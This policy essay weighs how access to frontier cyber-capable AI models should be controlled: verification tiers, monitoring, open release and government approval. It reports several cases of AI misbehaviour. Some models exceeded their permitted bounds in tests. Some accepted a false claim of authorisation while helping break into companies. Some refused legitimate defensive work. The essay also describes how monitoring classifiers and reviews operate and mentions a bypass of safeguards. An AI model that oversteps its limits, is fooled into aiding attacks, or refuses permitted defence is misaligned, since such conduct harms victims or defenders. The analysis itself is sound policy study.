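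To get Defense Access under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. The target for these decisions is two days. For Red Team Access it is two weeks, though high demand has made decisions take longer. Applicants for Red Team Access must also show evidence of competence. A testing firm can offer a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a vulnerability. A smaller firm without such proof needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with professional certificates, and a recent report, contract or client reference. Anthropic and the US government jointly review each new applicant for Specialized Access.

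Even a genuine security company can fail verification. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists other grounds for caution, such as the risk that someone could compel the organisation to hand over access, or a customer base that is mainly military, intelligence or police. Activities banned in every tier include extortion, denial-of-service attacks (which overwhelm a system until it stops working) and physical damage.

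Both companies also let approved security firms use their models to help clients who haven't applied for access themselves. Under Anthropic's rules, a firm with separate approval can use Claude on a customer's systems if its staff review the results and the customer never sees the model's raw output. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a partner programme that puts its models into security companies' products and services. The hospital could therefore get help with its own badly configured server, which it could not get under the small-group approach.

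### What an identity check leaves open

An identity check can confirm who a user is, but not what they will do with an exploit. A criminal without a record can pass it, and so can an employee who is about to turn on their employer. Permission is even harder to verify, because a tester may be authorised to attack one server but not another, and the developer often has only the tester's word. Supporters can reply that the check links a user's later actions to a real name. That should deter people who fear prosecution, but not someone who has a forged document or can live abroad safe from prosecution.

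Wide access also depends on monitoring. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* describes OpenAI's system for its summer models. One classifier scans every conversation, and on two of the three models a second classifier can pause an answer while another model checks it. Suspicious behaviour can lead to an automated review of the user's other conversations, then a manual review, and finally suspension or a ban. Under the April action plan, OpenAI can also tighten blocking, cut quotas, require a new login or move a user to a lower tier. Reviewers can learn more from a user's history than from a single request. An exploit for one server might be part of a routine test, but it would be hard to explain why the same user needed exploits for 30 unrelated companies.

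A monitor can't track an exploit once the user has copied it. Monitoring can also block legitimate work. OpenAI acknowledged this about the monitoring of Astra, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026).

Account theft is easier to prevent than deliberate misuse by approved users. A fake login page can collect a password, but a physical key will not sign in to the wrong site. In February, OpenAI relied on a photo of an ID. In June it moved to phishing-resistant logins for individuals on its most permissive models, and then to physical keys for all individual members, with a deadline of 1 October for existing members. From 15 December, Anthropic's Defense Access also requires phishing-resistant logins and no longer accepts API keys, which let software sign in and work for anyone who copies them. These measures do not stop an account owner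 from lending the login device to a friend or typing in the friend's requests.

The biggest weakness of a wide programme is that it has more members who could leak access. If each member has a one-in-1,000 chance of leaking access in a given year, and leaks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999ⁿ for n members. That is about 5% for 50 members and over 99% for 5,000. The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, since one of Glasswing's 50 firms may have hundreds of employees using the model. Also, someone who steals a login can use the model only until the developer notices, and doesn't get the weights.

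The expected harm is roughly the number of members, times the chance that each one leaks or misuses access, times the harm per day, times the days until the developer cuts them off. Wide access increases the number of members. Better logins reduce the chance of a leak or misuse, a weaker tier reduces the harm per day, and monitoring with quick revocation reduces the number of days. If a new model can do much more damage per day and the other safeguards stay the same, the number of members has to fall to keep the expected harm from rising. OpenAI's decision to keep looser safeguards on Astra for Red customers fits this reasoning. The case for wide access is therefore strongest for moderately dangerous capabilities, and for the most dangerous ones it comes close to the case for a small group.

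OpenAI's formal risk ratings do not determine how many people should have access to a model. GPT-5.6-Cyber received the same High rating as GPT-5.6 Sol, although it answered 95% of the advanced requests and Sol answered 1.5%. The Next Web objected that OpenAI's framework governs capability and not "who gets the keys". The criticism is fair, because a model that refuses less can be much more dangerous without being more capable.

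Identity checks also don't stop an honest user from losing control of the model. OpenAI warned in August that reduced safeguards bring risks from the model's own misbehaviour as well as from misuse. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that, in tests without the usual safety instructions, GPT-5.6-Cyber went beyond its permitted bounds in 5.51% of graded runs and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07%. If OpenAI's figures hold up in ordinary use, better training has removed most of this danger.

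OpenAI's plan to reach small organisations, including hospitals, schools and water utilities, through security firms also carries a risk, because an attacker who breaks into one of these firms may reach all its clients. TechInformed cited a report by the security company Guardz in which abuse of remote management tools, which these firms use to look after clients' computers, accounted for 26% of detections. The firms therefore need the kind of scrutiny that Glasswing members get.

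Some security researchers object from the opposite side, saying the limits on Daybreak Blue leave them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by The Vanguard USA. An identity check cannot slow these attackers, who never apply to OpenAI, but it does slow defenders who have to buy a security key, wait for a decision and then work within Blue's limits. How much that matters depends on how good the open-weight models are.

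## The case for general release

Advocates of general release think open-weight models are already so good that restrictions on American models mainly hold back defenders. The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, argued this in June 2026, while Anthropic had Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline because of the government's directive. In the institute's view, AI speeds up the long-standing race between attackers and defenders to find flaws but does not otherwise change it, so a bank, hospital or utility that waits for the best tool stays exposed for longer. The institute opposes access tiers set by either companies or regulators. Its case combines four independent arguments.

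### Attackers already have comparable models

The R Street Institute argued that attackers don't need a restricted model, citing CyberGym, a University of California, Berkeley benchmark that tests how often a model can reproduce known software flaws. Claude Opus 4.6, which anyone could use, scored 66.6%, against 83.1% for Mythos Preview. The institute also cited the start-up Aisle, which found that small open-weight models could spot some of the flaws that had made Mythos famous. The same month, two security companies rated GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on par with leading American models at finding flaws, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

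Much crime doesn't require advanced skill. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a young man in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with help from Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. He often gave only vague instructions, and the models worked out the rest. He told them that his targets had authorised the work, and they flagged a total of ten violations in more than 1,000 sessions. Uren thinks a model running on the man's own computer could now do the same job. However, the case also supports tiered access, because the models accepted a false claim of authorisation that a verification programme would at least have tried to check.

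Open-weight models also give attackers privacy. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Joshua Saxe argues from a long career in computer security that logging had deterred criminals from using hosted models, because the logs could later reveal their methods and targets. GLM-5.2 can run on eight high-end chips in a warehouse, where no developer can monitor its use. Saxe objected that the government had denied defenders access to Mythos, which Anthropic's staff monitor around the clock, just as attackers gained access to GLM-5.2.

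Supporters of tiers reply that models described as "comparable" can still be months behind. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that GLM-5.2 performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. So in June, the best open-weight model AISI had tested was still behind Mythos Preview.

The difference is also larger for exploits than the CyberGym scores suggest. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, gave several Claude models 18 recent Firefox security patches and had them work out how to attack unpatched copies of the browser. With safeguards off, Mythos Preview built eight working exploits and the public Opus 4.8 built two. Both replies rest on measurements, but AISI's deserves more trust because AISI sells no model. Xiao's team works for Anthropic,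 and few outsiders could use Mythos Preview to repeat the test.

The delay looked shorter by November. The evaluation company Vals had models attack simulated company networks, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian account of a WIRED story. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, with the looser safeguards that verified users get, met about 81% of the objectives, and an open-weight DeepSeek model met 73%. In the harder scenario, which required breaking into one company to reach another, they scored 27 and 21 out of 31. OpenAI also restricts a stronger model, GPT-6 Cyber, and attackers may be further behind that one.

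### The bank and the attacker

The R Street Institute argues that equal access favours the defender, using the example of a bank and an attacker who both use the same model to look for flaws in the bank's systems. The bank can give the model its source code, while the attacker usually has to probe from outside and may set off an alarm. The bank can also scan new code before customers use it. Above all, an attacker can use a flaw only until the bank finds and repairs it, and after that no other attacker can use it either.

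This advantage grows with repeated scans. For example, if the bank's software has 100 flaws that the model can find, and each scan finds half of those that remain, about three are left after five rounds of scanning and repair. An attacker who then runs the same model has little left to find, and will probably miss the same subtle flaws that the bank missed. An attacker with a better model could find them, which is why advocates want defenders to have the best model available.

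In *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, Saxe argues that defenders have more to gain than attackers because they start so far behind. He recalls that the testers his employers hired to break into their systems reached their goals alarmingly often. If attackers can already get in when they choose, finding a few more unknown flaws adds little to their power. Defenders are short of labour, and Saxe hopes that each security engineer might eventually direct a hundred AI agents that find and fix problems.

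The example works best for software that the bank wrote itself. A bank also runs a great deal of software from other companies, usually without the source code, and has to wait for the vendor to patch it. Attackers often get in through this kind of software. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) cites a finding by the security company Mandiant that the four most commonly exploited flaws of 2024 were all in devices at the edge of a network, such as firewalls.

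A vendor's patch can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to see what changed. In a second experiment, Xiao and colleagues gave models 21 Windows patches without the source code. Mythos Preview turned eight of them into exploits that gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine, at an average cost of about $2,000 each. Microsoft's managed update service typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of a customer's machines, and forces a restart only on day 11. The team estimated that the model would have finished all eight exploits before any of those machines received the update.

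Lacking the source code therefore hinders an attacker less than the bank example implies, and a repair is permanent only on machines that have installed it. Medical devices and industrial controls are harder to repair than a bank's computers, because often only the vendor can change their software or they cannot be stopped for maintenance. Some old equipment runs code that nobody maintains. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) points out that AI tools are getting better at analysing such code even when its source is secret. The owner may then learn of a flaw but be unable to repair it.

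Patching faster also carries risks. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airports in 2024, so a careful bank tests each patch before installing it. A bank can pay people to do this, but the hospital engineer may have to do it alone. Scanning source code also does not protect customers from scams, and Saxe himself lists long-running scams among the crimes that open-weight models could make easier.

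The patch experiments are the best reply to the bank example, and other researchers can repeat them on later models. They cover only one step of an attack, since a criminal must still find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. They also reveal a problem with tiers, because when a vendor in a restricted programme publishes a patch, outsiders can study it with whatever model they have. Opus 4.8 produced two Firefox exploits. Each extra patch these vendors publish gives attackers more material to use against organisations that install patches late.

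### Defenders missing from every list

There are so many organisations to defend that any selection will leave some out, and the R Street Institute notes that the early rounds favoured large companies. Saxe adds that whoever chooses the defenders also has to guess who will invent the next method of defence. Graduate students and professors did the foundational work on fuzzing, which finds flaws by feeding a program huge numbers of odd inputs. He would therefore give frontier models to students, hobbyists and junior engineers as well as to established security teams.

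In *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, Andrew Ng (2026), a computer scientist and prominent advocate of open models, describes his team's security review of OpenWorker, an open-source AI agent he had announced a week earlier. GPT-5.6 Sol mapped out possible attacks on the project's code and then stopped, while Fable 5's safeguards would have passed the work to a weaker model. His team finished the review with two Chinese open-weight models. The project was too new for any AI developer to have put it on a list of critical software.

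In July, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI hosting company. Hosted models refused to analyse the attack logs, and staff had little time to look for an alternative, so they used GLM-5.2 (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026). A developer might have known that Hugging Face was important without knowing which weekend it would need help.

Ee and Kraprayoon, who proposed a similar group of selected defenders in 2025, reply that a developer can protect organisations it has never heard of. It can start with cloud providers and security firms that already serve many customers, and with operators of power, water and transport systems. A paper summarised on Mediafax's page supports part of this argument. According to the summary, 13 large American firms in Glasswing disclosed about 40% more flaws than a comparison group of 26 large firms outside China. Anthropic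 chose those 13 firms, so they may have differed from the comparison group in other ways. The result also doesn't show whether any hospital benefited.

Supporters of tiered access would add a faster verification route for emergencies. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* reported that Diana Kelley, security chief at Noma Security, argued that the problem in the Hugging Face case was the lack of a verified path for responders. She overstated this a little, since OpenAI and Anthropic already had verification programmes in July, and their lower tiers now cover incident response. But even Anthropic's two-day target for decisions is a long wait during an attack that lasts a weekend. Ng's letter doesn't mention applying to either programme.

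### Competition for customers

The R Street Institute also expects defensive tools to improve faster when developers compete for customers than when officials or a few companies decide who gets access. If any security team can use any model, developers win customers by building a better one. Restricted access gives developers a reason to move money from research and security into lawyers, lobbyists and public relations. Large firms can afford this more easily than start-ups, and may grow complacent once they have set the industry's standards.

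Saxe is more concerned with the companies that build products on top of the models. To defend a network, somebody has to turn a model into dependable software that finds badly configured servers and helps staff fix them, and he thinks the market for such products is still immature. Vendors can't build them around a model they are not allowed to use. He also points to the disputes over encryption in the 1990s and over Metasploit, a free toolkit for running exploits. People feared that these tools would mainly help attackers, but in his account they helped defenders more. However, Metasploit needs an operator who knows what to ask for, whereas the hacker in Addis Ababa got far with vague requests.

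Competition has lowered prices. In November the Israeli company A Security tested models on web applications in which it had planted flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. The open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run, at $0.81 per confirmed flaw, while the closed models cost between $9.54 and $31.85. These figures exclude part of the cost of a full scan. At such prices a small security firm could test its clients far more often, but attackers could use the model at the same price.

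Supporters of tiers doubt that competition will help the weakest defenders. Ee and Kraprayoon argue that security vendors have little reason to build products for hospitals, utilities and ports, which form a small and fragmented market. They point to UPGRADE, a US government programme that is spending more than $40 million on tools to find and patch flaws in hospitals. Nobody can check whether the market would have produced the same tools without that spending, and the R Street Institute gives no figures on how quickly tools improve with or without tiers. Competition has also continued under tiers, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run rival programmes and all three widened access during 2026.

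### No restrictions or shorter ones

The R Street Institute comes close to rejecting all restrictions, but other critics allow for some. Ng (2026), in *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, accepts that models should refuse clearly criminal requests. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) calls the restrictions excessive and warns that they divert money from patching and concentrate power in a few companies and agencies. Yet it concedes that a temporary restriction "may have been the right choice" for Mythos, as the first model of its kind. Saxe says he would support locking down a frontier model if the evidence ever justified it.

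To show that every restriction does harm, advocates would have to show that defenders gain more than attackers from the first day of general release, even when attackers have no equivalent model. Only one of the four arguments, the one about the bank, could establish this, and it is weakest for organisations that patch slowly. To show that restrictions last too long, advocates need only show that developers keep them after attackers have caught up. On AISI's estimate, open-weight models should have matched GPT-5.5, released in April, by about November. In early December OpenAI still required verification before it would loosen GPT-5.5's safeguards. That restriction seems to have lasted too long, although AISI warned that its estimate might not hold for jumps in capability as large as those of GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview.

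In August, Z.ai announced a much shorter restriction, a two-week delay in releasing the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, because the model was so good at exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The security research firm Irregular later found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. That was the firm's best recorded result for an open model, though still behind the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

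Nathan Lambert, a researcher who supports open models, treated Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3's weights as a test of the warnings about Mythos. More than a month after the release, he wrote that GLM-5.3 had reached Mythos's level and little had changed, so the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos's weights had leaked in April. A wave of reported hacks and disclosures of critical flaws followed, which people called Black October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his claim but admits he is nervous about it. The damage he knew of had mostly been limited to companies that run large digital products.

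The disclosures alone prove little, because defenders also disclose more flaws when they search harder. The reported hacks are a bigger problem for Saxe's argument in June that breaches would already have surged if a shortage of unknown flaws were holding attackers back. Tracing the October breaches to GLM-5.3 would be evidence against the claim that general release favours defenders from the start, though no American company could have kept that model from attackers by restricting access to its own.

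## The case for government approval of users

Under the first two approaches, a company decides who may use its most dangerous models, and under general release nobody does. Supporters of government approval think a state should decide, because most of the people who would suffer from a bad decision have no say in it. An AI-assisted attack on a power grid could hurt millions of people who had never used an AI model. The state would have to restore power, care for the victims, and decide how to respond if a foreign government was behind it.

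A company can expect to profit from releasing a model even when its country can expect to lose. Suppose a model would earn its developer $2 billion and be worth another $5 billion to its customers, but has a 1% chance of helping an attacker cause $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the country loses $3 billion on average. If lawsuits and lost business could cost the developer at most $50 billion, its own expected loss is $0.5 billion, and it gains $1.5 billion on average. Some developers would hold such a model back anyway, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, but a country cannot count on all of them to do so.

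A government may also know things about an applicant that a developer cannot find out. A testing firm with a valid registration, certified staff and satisfied clients might pass a developer's verification even though an intelligence agency knows that the firm works for a foreign military. An agency that saw applications to every developer could also notice when someone turned away by Anthropic then applied to OpenAI.

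Finally, voters can remove a government that chooses badly, and courts and legislatures can demand its reasons. Anthropic accepts part of this argument. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic wrote the statement on the day the government shut down two of the company's models without such a process.

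### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking skills and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive systems, decides that threshold after consulting other officials.

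Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. Under the order's wording, the government would get the model even before a group such as Glasswing, though some press reports described this as a review before public release.

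The order expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence for releasing a model. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) attributes this limit to David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, who thought licensing would let the biggest AI companies capture their regulators. Trump had withdrawn an earlier version of the order amid concerns that it would make American AI less competitive, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*.

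Other parts of the order direct the government to help defenders in ways a single developer cannot. The Department of Homeland Security must help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. This provision is meant for defenders like the hospital engineer in the earlier example, whom no developer would pick by hand. The Treasury must set up a clearinghouse, with volunteers from industry, to keep organisations from duplicating each other's scans and to decide which repairs are most urgent.

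### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. A person close to the company told Reuters' Karen Freifeld that the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release. Three days after the release, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials that researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, according to PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*.

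Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the same day. He ordered the company to apply for an "individually-validated license" before transferring either model to any foreign country or foreign person, as News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported. His stated reason was an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain or use the models. American export law can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

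After receiving the letter, Anthropic cut off everyone, including Americans, because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

Officials say they used the export controls only after persuasion failed. In a series of tense calls that day, Amodei argued his case to National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others. Politico's *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* reports that officials had run Amazon's findings past the NSA and felt they had "proof". Sacks said Amodei had refused to fix the problem or take the model down, Digital Today reported. A senior White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

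Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow problem, and that Lutnick's letter contained no details. Anthropic's account and the officials' account could both be true, since officials could have pleaded for hours without giving Anthropic written evidence. If the officials are right about the calls, they asked for a voluntary pause before compelling the company to act, which is how most people would want a regulator to behave.

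Another possible reason for the government's limits was the worry, reported in Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, that China could use Mythos to attack American systems or copy it by training another model on its answers. An intelligence service is better placed than a developer to discover Chinese access to a model. However, it was unclear which organisation had used Mythos or how the White House knew, so outsiders could not judge how serious the concern was.

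### Restoration, and a second restricted model

On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's foreign staff, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. In his second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he says talks with Anthropic led to "significant progress" and reserves the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 stayed offline. Restoring Mythos 5 first made sense, even though it has fewer safeguards, because officials could check a short list of organisations but not the public.

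OpenAI had begun a limited preview of GPT-5.6 Sol earlier that day. It wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that the government had requested the limit and that the company had given officials the participants' names. About 20 customers had approval at first, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). OpenAI accepted the arrangement as the quickest route to a wide release, but wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from users, including cyber defenders and partners abroad. It released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

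Lutnick withdrew the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June after another evaluation of the risk that they would reach the wrong users, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned the next day with a stricter classifier. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised officials earlier access to major new models and their safeguards, and quick notice of serious bypasses. It also promised staff and computing power for joint research, and help with a voluntary industry-wide standard.

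Supporters of government approval can call this a success because the Commerce Department got tighter safeguards and closer cooperation in less than three weeks, without a new law. But Anthropic said some of these commitments built on nearly two years of earlier work with the government, so it might have made them anyway.

### Was the directive justified?

Two days after the directive, 54 security professionals and vendors published an open letter asking Lutnick and Cairncross to lift it. Poireault (2026), in *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models*, reported that they also wanted an open, scientific process for judging AI risks in future. The signatories accepted that the two models were good at finding and exploiting flaws. But they argued that other American and Chinese models could do the same work, so the government had taken the models away from defenders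 for no good reason. The letter had 126 signatures when SC Media published *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*.

Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who led the effort, told reporters that almost nobody in the industry saw "any factual basis for this action". He had read an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk beyond those that other public models, including Chinese ones, already pose. If the administration wanted to beat China in AI, he said, this was "about the dumbest thing they could possibly do", the Winnipeg Free Press reported.

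Some security professionals criticised the letter. Davi Ottenheimer opposed the directive but accused some signatories of playing down a model they had earlier described as a threat. Zack Korman, co-founder of the security start-up Embroidery, said the letter's statements contradicted each other. Many signatories ran companies that build or buy security tools, so they had a commercial interest in keeping access.

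The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* gives the best argument for the government's decision. Anthropic had itself judged the version without safeguards too dangerous to release to the public. If people could easily get past Fable 5's safeguards, the public version might be nearly as dangerous, and governments intervene when other technologies pose risks on that scale.

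The dispute therefore depends on whether the reported bypass gave users hacking skills that only Mythos-class models have. Anthropic tested several weaker models and reported that they could produce the same results. It also said that researchers at the Commerce Department's own testing centre considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Officials relied on the NSA's review, which outsiders could not examine. The public evidence favours Anthropic, though the company supplied most of it. A secret review might be right, but voters cannot hold a government to account for it.

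A rule based on nationality also fit the problem poorly. If Fable 5's safeguards had failed, they had failed for American criminals too. The directive as written would have let those criminals keep their access while locking out a British engineer at an Ohio hospital and any foreign Anthropic employees who could have helped repair the safeguards. Lutnick probably chose export controls because they were the strongest power he could use that afternoon.

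Lawyers doubted that Lutnick had even that power. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes two novel steps by the department, which treated an AI model itself as controlled technology and use of the model over the internet as an export. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no source code or technology. A bill in Congress would give it authority over remote access, which suggests that some legislators think it lacks that authority now. Lutnick also relied on a rule about military intelligence users in particular countries to demand a licence worldwide. The firm calls this unprecedented, though it accepts that the models' reported skills give the security concern a factual basis.

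An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog adds that the letter covered the models, not any particular answer they might give, and that the department has said potential access does not count as a release. One customer with employees in Canada sued to have the directive struck down. These objections to the directive would not stop Congress from passing a law that gives an agency clear authority to approve users.

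Four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick for the missing explanation on 18 June. *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026) contains 12 questions, including whether other public models had the same capability, whether the department had tested them by the same standard, and who could restore access. Just Security argued that the department could end the speculation by publishing guidance on the threat and on what a developer must do to remove that threat.

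### What can go wrong when officials choose

Officials are likely to refuse too many applicants, just as the developer in the earlier example is likely to release too readily. The public will blame officials if they approve a user who then attacks a bank, but if they turn down a hospital and a thief later exploits a flaw that the hospital could have found, hardly anyone will connect the theft to their decision. A law could correct for this bias by setting deadlines and giving rejected applicants a right of appeal.

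The NSA has a conflict of interest as well. According to the Center for AI Safety, the Financial Times reported that the agency was using Mythos to conduct cyberattacks. When a defender fixes a flaw, an agency that breaks into foreign systems may lose a way in. The NSA knows enough about attacks to be a good judge of dangerous models, but it also has a reason to keep those models from some defenders.

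Approval can also come to depend on political favour. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-wrote a bipartisan AI bill, said the administration was choosing winners company by company with "No law. No process. No oversight." Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy non-profit, expected AI companies to spend their time pleasing regulators instead of customers. Anthropic was already in a bitter dispute with the government, which had put it on a national security blacklist after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Without published criteria, outsiders could not tell whether the directive was a security decision or part of that dispute.

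The government's treatment of OpenAI counts somewhat against the second explanation, because OpenAI also had to start with a short list of approved customers. But the government made a request to OpenAI, while it sent Anthropic a binding order. Digital Today reported that officials attributed the order to Anthropic's refusal to cooperate and had no plan to impose export controls on other AI companies.

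Government approval could also be too slow. OpenAI said that the government's reviews of its model were not sustainable, according to Axios. At 20 customers a fortnight, officials would approve about 520 a year, so OpenAI's earlier objection to deciding centrally who gets to defend themselves applies to a government as much as to a company. Officials can approve users individually only in a very small top tier, unless they publish criteria that companies can apply on their behalf.

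### What defenders lost

According to OODA Loop's *Early Users of Anthropic Mythos Still Have Access After US Order*, some defenders kept using the older Mythos Preview after the directive shut down Mythos 5 and Fable 5. They were among the roughly 200 organisations in Glasswing and included banks and technology firms. Only Cisco and the security company Dragos officially confirmed their continued access, and Anthropic declined to comment, according to heise online's *Anthropic's AI Mythos*.

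ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had been invited to join Glasswing but then learned that it would not get access, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic's Mythos still accessible to early users despite US shutdown order*. It was unclear how Anthropic was deciding which members could keep access. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* concluded that access had depended on the export rule, not on merit.

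For at least two weeks, partners that kept Mythos Preview lost only the improvements Mythos 5 offered over it. The public lost Fable 5 for about 18 days, but that model's safeguards already blocked much security work, and Anthropic's other public models stayed online. Korman pointed out that most defenders could not have used Mythos's security capabilities in any case, because Glasswing was so exclusive.

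Defenders still described drawbacks. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026), Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, said the halt had interrupted companies that were still learning how to use such models for defence. She also warned that a ban on foreign nationals could split security teams, slow patching and push people towards less transparent workarounds. An anonymous cyber law expert feared that developers would stop volunteering for government tests if a test could lead to a shutdown.

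None of the speakers supported these opinions with measurements. Glasswing's first 50 or so partners found 10,000 serious flaws in about two months. At that rate, a complete two-week stop would have delayed the discovery of about 2,300 flaws, which is a rough upper limit for one kind of loss. The actual number was probably much smaller, because some partners kept Mythos Preview. The shutdown may have delayed few repairs, since partners were already finding flaws faster than maintainers could fix them. Nobody appears to have counted the patches that the shutdown delayed, the attacks that succeeded because of it, or the attacks that it prevented.

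### Government review after the directive

When Lutnick withdrew the controls, developers no longer needed his permission to offer Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to foreigners. The withdrawal did not settle whether the department could lawfully impose such controls on another model. Mayer Brown suggested that the department could instead publish a technical definition of the models it is concerned about, so that developers would know in advance which ones need a licence.

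The executive order set up a different kind of review, which depends on the developer's consent. The NSA's director can designate a model as covered, but that alone does not require the developer to submit the model or delay its release. Google was using a voluntary process for pre-release access when it launched Gemini 4 Argon in September.

In December 2026, Anthropic and the US government jointly reviewed new applicants for Specialized Access, the top tier of Anthropic's verification programme. This was the closest arrangement at the time to government approval of users. In June, Anthropic had asked for binding rules that apply equally to all frontier model developers, so that defenders could know in advance whether they would have access.

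## How long restrictions keep attackers behind

The four positions differ mainly on how soon attackers will catch up. What counts as too soon depends on how much of the vulnerable software the selected defenders maintain, how fast they fix it, and how long everyone else has to wait for access.

### When a restriction breaks even

An invented example extends the earlier single-vendor calculation to include defenders who aren't selected for early access. A share s of the flaws a new AI model can find is in software that selected defenders look after. They start repairing at once, at a rate of r a month, so a fraction e^(−rt) of their flaws is still open after t months and an average flaw lasts 1/r months. Attackers get equal capability after A months. Everyone else gets the model after L months, and A is less than L. Exposure is the number of months a flaw is open while attackers have a model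 that can find it.

If the developer releases the model to everyone on day one, attackers start searching that day, and the selected defenders' flaws add s/r months of exposure. If the developer restricts the model, attackers start A months later, when only a fraction e^(−rA) of those flaws is left, and the exposure falls to s·e^(−rA)/r months. The restriction therefore reduces exposure by s(1 − e^(−rA))/r months.

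Everyone else can start repairing only when they get the model. After a day-one release, they and the attackers start together. Under the restriction, attackers start in month A and these defenders in month L, so all their flaws stay exposed for an extra L − A months. From then on their repairs go at the same pace as they would have gone after a day-one release. The restriction therefore costs (1 − s)(L − A), and it reduces total exposure if

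s(1 − e^(−rA))/r > (1 − s)(L − A).

The table shows the results for r = 0.25, which means an average repair takes four months, and L = 6. It gives the months of exposure saved and added, averaged over all flaws.

| Share s of flaws with selected defenders | Attackers' delay A, in months | Exposure saved | Exposure added | Effect of the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4 | 1.52 | 0.80 | Helps |
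| 0.6 | 2.9 | 1.24 | 1.24 | Breaks even |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.53 | 2.00 | Harms |
| 0.3 | 4 | 0.76 | 1.40 | Harms |
| 0.3 | 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.84 | Breaks even |

The length of the restriction, L, affects only how much exposure the restriction adds. Once attackers have caught up, each further month adds exposure without preventing any, so a developer that could predict that moment would lift the restriction then.

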